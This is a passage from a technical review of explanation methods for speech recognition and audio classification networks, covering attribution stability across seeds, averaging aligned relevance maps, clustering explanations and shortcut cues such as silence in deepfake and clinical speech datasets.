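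Shen and colleagues averaged the scores within 20-millisecond frames and within whole words, but this helped little. The pattern stayed the same, and no combination exceeded 0.6 on the intent tasks. This surprised them, since averaging should smooth out small variations. One possible reason is that they averaged positive and negative scores without removing the signs. Large values may have cancelled, leaving small remainders whose order could easily change.

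Masking whole words worked much better, but only for intents. With whole words masked, leave-one-out and LIME reached what the researchers consider acceptable reliability for the action and object, with somewhat lower overlap for the location. The form of the input also made less difference. These results are encouraging for the word scores that Pastor and colleagues computed on the same commands. However, masking words is also an easier test, because the top 20% of a five-word command is a single word, so the networks only have to agree on which word ranks highest.

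No combination was consistently reliable for gender and speaker identity. Shen and colleagues suggest that the evidence for these tasks is redundant and spread over the whole recording. If so, the overlap score may exaggerate the disagreement. When 50 positions have nearly equal scores, tiny differences decide which ten rank highest, so two almost identical attributions can have an overlap of 0.2.

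### Whether equally accurate networks use the same cues

Shen and colleagues treat low overlap as a fault of the explanations. This assumes that highly accurate networks with the same starting weights and training data use similar cues. If the networks use different cues, faithful explanations of them should differ.

To support the assumption, the researchers measured agreement among the nine networks with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

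| Task | Kappa, recordings with at least one error | Kappa, all recordings | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.356 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Speaker | 0.677 | 0.983 | 99.0% |
| Action | 0.520 | 0.997 | 99.7% |
| Object | 0.602 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Location | 0.591 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

The near-perfect agreement across all recordings is weak evidence that the networks use the same cues, because networks that are almost always right will mostly agree whatever cues they use. Agreement was only moderate on the recordings with errors, which are more informative. Part of the low overlap may therefore reflect real differences between the networks, especially for gender.

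However, the kappa of 0.356 is not strong evidence of such differences. An accuracy of 99.9% on about 2,400 test recordings means two or three errors per network, so kappa is based on a few dozen recordings at most. If both answers are equally common and exactly one of the nine networks is wrong on each recording, kappa is 0.56. With two wrong, it is 0.22. The reported value lies between these, as we would expect if one or two networks had misclassified each of a few hard recordings.

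The design of the gender task is another reason for doubt. It used the same 40 speakers as the speaker task, where the test voices have to occur in the training data. If the gender task also used the same split, a network could have reached 99.9% by memorising which voices belong to men and which to women, and each of the nine networks could have done so differently.

Research on other networks shows that models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a text model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some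 copies used syntax on such tests, while others treated a sentence almost as an unordered set of words.

Speech models can diverge in the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech recogniser six times from identical starting weights. The resulting networks' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, where the network that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. The networks must differ internally, though they could still use the same cues on familiar speech and diverge only on unfamiliar speech.

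*If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) tests whether the frequencies that are enough for one network are also enough for others. For each recording, Kelly and Chockler searched for a minimal set of frequencies that let one network give its original answer with at least half its original confidence, then played only those frequencies to other networks. Five emotion networks were 82% to 91% accurate, but when given the frequencies found for one of them, the others gave the same answer only 11% to 25% of the time on average. Guessing among the seven emotions would match about 14% of the time.

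When two fake-speech detectors were both 99% accurate, the second accepted 88% of the first one's frequency sets, but the first accepted only 25% of the second's. This suggests that the detectors use different cues but doesn't prove it. A recording usually has several minimal sets, and Kelly and Chockler tested only one. A second network may also reject a few isolated frequencies because they sound unnatural, even if it uses them in a full recording. Their networks also differed in more than the random seed.

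Two studies outside speech give Shen and colleagues' assumption some support. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained each of seven pretrained models on a new task with 14 seeds. How well a model generalised depended mostly on its pretraining, and only borderline models varied much between seeds. Shen and colleagues' nine networks for each task all started from the same pretrained model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that attributions agreed strongly within one type of model and much less across types. Shen and colleagues' networks were all of one type, so by this standard their explanations should have agreed better.

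But identical answers don't guarantee similar explanations from gradient methods. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any network with two possible answers, there is another that matches its answer on every input but has completely different gradients, except near where the answer changes. The assumption is plausible for intents, where the words leave few other cues to use, and doubtful for gender and speaker identity.

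### Separating unstable explanations from different cues

Swapping explanations between networks would help settle this. We explain one recording for networks A and B, mask the 20% of the recording with the highest scores in A's map, and run both networks on the masked recording. Then we do the same with B's map. The invented figures below show how far we'd expect the class score to fall in two extreme cases.

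| Sound masked | Same cues, unstable maps: fall in A | Same cues, unstable maps: fall in B | Different cues, faithful maps: fall in A | Different cues, faithful maps: fall in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20% from A's map | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Top 20% from B's map | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If both networks use the same cues and the maps are just noisy, each map marks part of the shared evidence, and masking the sound it ranks highest lowers both networks' scores equally. If the cues differ and the maps are faithful, masking with each map mainly lowers the score of the network it explains. Random masks of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from masking itself. If the evidence is redundant, all the drops might be small, so we should also keep only the top-ranked sound and see which network still gives its original answer.

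LIME needs one more control, explaining the same network twice with different random masks. Shen and colleagues compared LIME's explanations only between networks, so the low overlap they found could come largely from LIME's random sampling.

Applying several explanation methods to each of the nine networks would also help. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) does this for text with ten networks that differ only in their seed. If a preference for certain words came from the network, every method should show it. The methods showed different preferences, so at least some of them introduce preferences that don't come from the network.

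Planted cues would make the test more decisive. We could train nine networks on recordings in which a cough marks one answer, and confirm that removing the cough changes each network's answer. Because the networks would share a known cue, any low overlap between their explanations would come from the explanation method. Next, we could put a cough and a short beep at different points in the same recordings, and train some networks to rely on the cough and others on the beep. Explanations from the two groups should overlap little. If the overlap stayed high, the method would be responding to the recording rather than the network.

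## Combining many explanations into an account of how a network processes speech

A map can pass all these tests and still explain only one recording. To learn how a network usually recognises [t], we have to combine the maps for many [t]s, and the obvious way is to average them.

Simple averaging fails because the sound occurs at a different time in each recording. Suppose three relevance maps cover five time steps each, and all the relevance falls on the first step in one map, the third in another and the fifth in the last. Their average is (0.33, 0, 0.33, 0, 0.33), which resembles none of them. With hundreds of recordings, the average spreads evenly across the time steps. If we first shift each map so that its peak is in the middle, the average is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

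### Aligning recordings before averaging them

Neuroscientists have the same problem with electrical recordings of the brain, where unrelated activity obscures the response to a sound. They present the sound many times, line up the recordings at the moment the sound begins, and average them. The unrelated activity cancels out, leaving the event-related potential. A trained network always gives the same response to the same input, so averaging its responses instead removes differences between speakers and pronunciations.

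Krug and Stober adapted this idea to their letter-predicting network under the name normalised averaging of aligned inputs (NAvAI). A network that transcribes whole sentences has no clear stimulus onset, so they assumed that a letter occurs where the network's prediction depends most on the input, and centred each stretch of spectrogram on that point. They averaged all the stretches in which the network had predicted the same letter and subtracted the average over all letters. Without the subtraction, the averages for "a" and "t" looked nearly the same, because all speech has more energy at low frequencies.

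Without alignment, no letter had a distinct pattern. With alignment by gradients, "a" had two bands, near 700 and 2,700 Hz, and "t" had a short burst across all frequencies. Alignment by LRP kept the bands but lost the burst, probably because small timing errors erase a short burst but not a longer vowel.

However, NAvAI averages the recordings themselves, so it shows what recordings of "a" have in common. Krug and Stober warn that the network may not use both bands. Their next method, neuron activation profiles (NAPs), averaged hidden-layer activations but dropped the alignment and sorted each filter's averages by size, which discards their timing. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* restored the alignment and weighted the activations by their gradients (GradNAPs).

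The latest version, saliency-adjusted neuron activation profiles (SNAPs), comes from *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*. Software cuts the recordings into overlapping stretches of 206 time steps, or about 1.6 seconds, which is as much as the network can use for one output. In each layer, it finds the time t at which some unit u has the largest product of activation and absolute gradient, |g_u(t)| · a_u(t), and moves that time to the centre. It smooths the gradients slightly beforehand, so that an isolated spike doesn't decide the alignment. The profile for a phoneme p is then

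SNAP_u(t) = [mean of a_u(t) for p − mean of a_u(t) overall] · s_u(t)

where s is the average gradient for that phoneme, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A filter that averages 5 for [t] and 3 overall, with s = 0.5, gets a value of 1. A filter that averages 8 for [t] and 3 overall gets 0 if s is 0, because it responds to [t] without influencing the output. A filter that averages 6 for every phoneme also gets 0, even if the network couldn't work without it. SNAPs therefore show what distinguishes one phoneme from the rest, which may be only part of what the network needs.

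Multiplying two averages can also produce an influence that is absent from every recording. Suppose a filter has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0 in half the recordings, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of 1 in the other half. The product is 0 in every recording, but the averages are 1 and 0.5, and their product is 0.5. Averaging the products instead would avoid this.

### Checking the alignment

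The method depends on finding the right moment, so the researchers tested it on TIMIT's hand-marked phonemes. They trained two networks to predict phonemes and checked whether the centre of each stretch fell on the phoneme the network predicted.

| Network | Right phoneme in the centre before alignment | After alignment | Within 16 ms after alignment | Average error after alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
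| 6 layers | 3.7% | 59.3% | 80.3% | 26 ms |
| 12 layers | 3.6% | 38.8% | 58.6% | 37 ms |

The highest possible score was 93.6%, because in the other stretches the predicted phoneme didn't occur at all.

The improvement is large, but the starting point of 3.7% is suspiciously low. Guessing among about 60 phonemes would be right 1.7% of the time, so these networks evidently don't output a phoneme when it occurs. Their training allowed this because it gave them the order of the phonemes but not their times. If the delay is nearly constant, shifting every stretch by the same amount would also have raised the 3.7% considerably. Comparing against a constant shift would show how much the gradients add.

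The researchers attribute the deeper network's lower figures to overfitting. They argue that the alignment still works, but that the network has memorised its training data and predicts some phonemes from sound elsewhere in the recording. Six of its seven worst-aligned phonemes were the near-silent closures before sounds such as [p] and [t], so they expected the network to predict a closure from the burst after it, but they found no such pattern when they inspected the data. The test has the same weakness as the LIME test on TIMIT, because it can't distinguish a wrong alignment from a network that uses other evidence. Silencing the sound at the alignment point and, in a separate test, the marked phoneme would show which of them the deeper network relies on.

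### What the profiles and layers showed

Profiles of the input layer are readable because they are averages of spectrograms. The vowels of "father" and "bat" shared a band near 700 Hz and differed in a second band, near 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "bat". These bands are roughly the first two formants, blurred by averaging over speakers. The profile for the letter "a" looked like the vowel of "bat", evidently the letter's most common pronunciation in the data, and its other pronunciations were barely visible in the average. The researchers therefore recommend averaging only over groups whose members are alike, such as single phonemes.

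In every layer, the profiles faded to zero away from the centre. The researchers conclude that the network rarely uses all 1.6 seconds of its context and could be smaller. But averaging alone could produce this fading if the network used a different piece of distant context in each sentence, because those pieces would cancel out just as unaligned maps do.

Profiles of deeper layers can't be read as pictures, so the researchers clustered them to see which phonemes each layer treats alike. They judged the clusters by the Silhouette score,

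s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a phoneme's average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6.

To test the score, they built a network in which they knew where to expect phonemes. They trained five layers to recognise phonemes, froze them, and trained further layers on top to predict letters. In layer 5, this network had an average score of 0.15, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary letter network. But they tried four settings for how close profiles must be to share a cluster, and the expected jump from layer 4 to layer 5 appeared at only two of them.

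In the ordinary network, the score was a poor guide to which layers had the clearest clusters. Phonemes scored lowest in layer 5, even though their clusters were easiest to recognise there, with separate groups of nasals, hissing sounds, plosives and vowels. Letters scored highest in the same layer, but mainly because "j", which the network had predicted in only 160 of about 330,000 stretches, stood apart from the rest.

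The clusters are also somewhat open to interpretation. In layer 5, the phonemes of the pre-trained network formed one large cluster, which the researchers took as a sign that the layer separates individual phonemes evenly. The phonemes of the ordinary network formed several clusters, which they took as a sign that the layer represents categories of sounds. Both readings are reasonable, but accepting both means that almost any result could count as a good representation of phonemes.

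The layer in which phoneme groups appear also varies between studies. Earlier GradNAPs of an 11-layer network trained on audiobooks showed recognisable groups only from layer 10 onwards. In the 12-layer network trained on TIMIT, the groups were clear in layer 5 and gone by the output layer. The training data and clustering settings differed, and the phoneme labels for the audiobooks came from software that predicts pronunciation from spelling, so neither result establishes where speech networks in general represent phonemes.

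### Comparing maps with measured formants

If phonemes are already marked in a recording, we can compare each map with acoustic measurements instead of searching for a common moment. *Echoes of Phonetics* does this for a 113-million-parameter recogniser with a Conformer encoder and a Transformer decoder. The researchers ran it on 3,150 TIMIT recordings, in which seven speakers read each of 450 sentences, and kept the 2,191 that it transcribed without error. They explained every word with SPES, which masks patches of the spectrogram, and treated the highest-scoring 3% of each map as "salient".

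They then measured the first four formants at the midpoint of each vowel, the strongest frequency at the midpoint of each fricative (a hissing consonant such as [s] or [f]), and the strongest frequency in the burst of each plosive. The spectral match is the percentage of cases in which the measured frequency was salient.

| Measured frequency | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1, average over vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
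| F2, average over vowels | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| F3, average over vowels | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| F4, average over vowels | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Peak of "sh" | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Peak of /s/ | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Peak of /f/ | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| Peak of /v/ | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Burst of /t/ | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Burst of /k/ | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Burst of /p/ | 22.1% | 22.0% |

Phonetics would predict the order of the formants, since F1 and F2 do most to identify a vowel. The timing of the salient regions also makes sense, since they usually covered nearly all of a vowel and covered the release of a plosive more fully than the closure before it.

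The percentages are harder to interpret than their order because the chance level can be much higher than 3%. In a three-second sentence, 3% of the map equals 90 milliseconds at all frequencies. If all of it falls within a word that lasts 300 milliseconds, it covers 30% of that word, and a frequency picked at random would match 30% of the time. By that standard, the figure for F4 could be due to chance, while those for F1 and F2 are well above it. The chance level also rises with the length of the sentence. Measuring the match for random frequencies at the same moments would show how far above chance each cue is.

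The researchers take the higher figures for men's vowels to mean that the recogniser captures them better, but the difference could also come from the measurement. A voice has energy only at multiples of F0, so a formant can be up to 110 Hz from the nearest harmonic when F0 is 220 Hz, but only up to 55 Hz away when F0 is 110 Hz. SPES builds its patches around energy, so it may mark the harmonic and miss the measured formant more often in women's voices. F1 also matched less often in vowels with a high tongue position, such as those of "see" and "too" (36% to 56%), than in the vowels of "father" and "bat" (86% to 97%). F1 is low in the high vowels, and the researchers suggest that the salient region may shift towards F0.

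The results for /f/ and /v/ don't show how the recogniser identifies these sounds. It transcribed all these sentences correctly, so it must have had some evidence for the words that contain them. The measurement may have missed this evidence. The noise of /f/ is spread over a wide range with no clear peak, so its strongest frequency is close to arbitrary, and a network that used the whole range would match it only by chance. The network may also use the neighbouring vowels, whose formants shift as the lip moves towards the teeth. Or it may hardly need the /f/, because SPES explains whole words, and a recogniser can probably identify "coffee" without its middle consonant. The researchers mention unspecified compensatory mechanisms and leave them for later work. A good next step would be to explain why the network chooses one word over the other in pairs such as "fin" and "thin", where it has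 to identify the consonant.

### Clustering maps to find different strategies

Averaging explanations by phoneme relies on the network recognising each phoneme in only one way. If it has several ways, the average mixes them and a rare one may disappear, as happened with the less common pronunciations of "a".

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) instead clusters the maps of individual decisions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for networks that get the right answer from the wrong evidence. The paper's method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes an LRP map for each image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and measures how similar each pair is. "Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix, not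 to the frequencies of a sound. If W holds the similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of W, the number of eigenvalues of D − W close to zero is the number of separate groups. For example, if four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

SpRAy found four groups among images that a classifier had labelled "horse". In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it lay on a photographer's source tag, which appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse images. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the answer to "horse". SpRAy also revealed that another network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding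 at the edges of the image. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps by eye.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on images and Atari games. Applying it directly to speech would bring back the problem of timing, because two maps that mark the same [s] at different moments would look different. One remedy is to cluster scores that have no time axis, such as Vielhaben and colleagues' relevance per frequency or Parekh and colleagues' relevance per spectral pattern. Parekh and colleagues plotted the latter for a whole test set of street noise to check whether the explanations were coherent. Frequencies also need alignment, because a network that always used F0 would produce relevance near 110 Hz for one speaker and 220 Hz for another. The clusters might then separate men from women even though the network used the same strategy for both. Scores without a time axis also can't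 show that a network specifically uses the silence at the beginning of a recording.

Finding only one cluster doesn't prove that a network uses only one strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a misleading cue, and found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. SpRAy could therefore easily miss a shortcut that affects only a handful of recordings.

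### From a suspected cue to a tested claim

A group of similar maps suggests that the network uses a certain cue. To turn this into a general claim, we need to measure how the cue is distributed over the dataset, then alter the cue and see whether the network's answers change. Research on silence in fake-speech detection includes all of these steps, though they are spread across several studies.

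*Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) describes early work in which LIME explanations of replay detectors highlighted the intervals without speech. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) describes how a different method led to a similar suspicion. A network trained on the last four seconds of each recording did much better than one trained on the first four. The researchers examined recordings that the better network had classified confidently and found that the replayed ones tended to end with more silence. They then altered this silence and argued that removing it from a replayed recording is enough to make a detector accept the recording as genuine.

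*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) measured the silence at the beginning and end of recordings in ASVspoof 2019, which includes synthetic and converted speech. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), genuine recordings had significantly more of this silence than fakes, and a model given only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance. Trimming the silence made strong published detectors less accurate.

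Silence at the end of a recording was a sign of a fake in the dataset of replayed recordings but of genuine speech in the other dataset. The statement that the detector relies on silence is therefore incomplete without the dataset and whether silence indicated fake or genuine speech.

Trimming alone also leaves doubt, because the detector may only be reacting to an unfamiliar, abrupt start. Changes that push the answer in a predicted direction are more convincing, as with the rescaled frequencies in the AudioMNIST gender test. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* describes attacks of this kind, which deceive detectors by attaching silence to a recording. Its masking experiments also separate two cues that an average over all fakes would have merged: the proportion of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, while the sound within the silence mattered for detecting voice conversion,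 where software changes one person's voice into another's.

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained wav2vec 2.0 models on the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture to an interviewer. They trained separate networks on the full recordings, the participants' speech and the silences. They repeated this after removing steady noise and equalising the volume, and did the same with a set of Mandarin recordings.

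| Training and test recordings | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise removed and volume equalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitt, full recordings | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Pitt, participants' speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Pitt, silences | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, full recordings | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Mandarin, participants' speech | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Mandarin, silences | 57.3% | 58.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the Mandarin data, so the processing probably did not destroy real signs of the disease. The silences in the Pitt recordings must contain background noise or some other trace of the recording conditions that differs between the groups.

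Like a probe, a network trained on silences shows only what information is available. Liu and colleagues have better evidence that a network trained on speech uses that information. They trained a network only on the Pitt participants' speech and tested it only on the interviewer's speech, and it still identified who had Alzheimer's 83.1% of the time. Interviewers may talk differently to people with the disease, but this probably accounts for only part of the result, because the same experiment in Mandarin gave 64.1%. The network had learned something that the two voices in a recording share, most likely the background.

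Correcting one cue may leave others in place. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers to detect dysarthria in TORGO, using decision trees on 88 acoustic measurements instead of a deep network. Shapley values ranked measurements of loudness highest. Loudness depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it, so the researchers gave all recordings the same average level and trained again. On full recordings, the F1 score was 0.82 before the change and 0.83 after. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, has a maximum of 1, and is unrelated to the formant also called F1. Shapley values now ranked variation in the first formant and in a measure of spectral shape highly, but the silences still distinguished dysarthric speakers from the others. A classifier given only the silences scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 before.

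The original Shapley values may have been right about the original classifier, but it would be a mistake to conclude that loudness was the only shortcut in the data. The silent TORGO files that ranked high among influential training examples also fit the suspicion that something other than speech reveals the label. The scores are still uncertain, because the test set has only three of TORGO's 15 speakers and the software that selected the silences may have left in some faint or slurred speech.

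### From an average to a single recording

Suppose a network recognises "stop" from the [s] in 60% of recordings and from the vowel in the other 40%. The average attributions are 0.6 for the [s] and 0.4 for the vowel. These averages are correct, but they seem to describe a network that combines both cues in each recording, when this one uses only one at a time. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the sounds that mattered to a fake-speech detector also varied from speaker to speaker, so an average over speakers may not accurately describe which sounds mattered for any one of them.

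Counts are more informative than averages here. For a network that classifies heartbeats, Vielhaben and colleagues found that the most relevant "frequency" was zero, meaning the average level of the signal, in 44.3% of recordings. We then know what share of the maps fit that description, but we would still have to check a given recording to learn whether its map does.

The match of 71.4% for F1 in men's vowels is a count of this kind. It gives us some reason to expect F1 to be salient in another vowel from a similar sentence, but that expectation would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. People often most want explanations of the recogniser's mistakes, but the match is even weaker evidence about those, because *Echoes of Phonetics* left out every sentence with an error.

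Interventions on a whole dataset have the same limit. If trimming the silence raises a detector's error rate from 5% to 15%, trimming has changed at least 10% of the answers, and possibly more, since some errors may have become correct answers. But we can't tell from the error rate whether silence decided any particular answer. To find out, we have to trim that recording and run the detector on it, using the result from the whole dataset to choose which cues to test.

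### From the location of the evidence to the computation

Even faithful maps that agree across every recording show only where the evidence lies. For example, two networks could recognise the vowel of "bat" by different rules. One requires F1 to be above 500 Hz and F2 above 1,500 Hz, while the other requires F2 to be more than twice F1. Given a vowel with formants at 700 and 1,900 Hz, both networks would detect the vowel of "bat", and faithful maps of both would highlight the same two bands. A comparison with measured formants would not distinguish the networks either.

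An experiment can distinguish the two networks. A vowel with formants at 700 and 1,300 Hz satisfies neither rule. If we raise both formants by 20%, as in a speaker with a shorter vocal tract, they move to 840 and 1,560 Hz. The first network then outputs "bat", but the second doesn't, because the ratio hasn't changed. This kind of test requires two specific hypotheses about the computation, which averaging over maps won't produce.

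Looking inside the network helps, but we still need hypotheses. Clusters of SNAPs show which phonemes a layer treats alike, but not whether later layers use the grouping. Patching can show that a component matters, as it did for the attention heads involved in Whisper's repetitions. If patching showed that one filter was decisive for "bat", that filter could still be applying either rule, and we would have to shift the formants and watch its activation to find out which.
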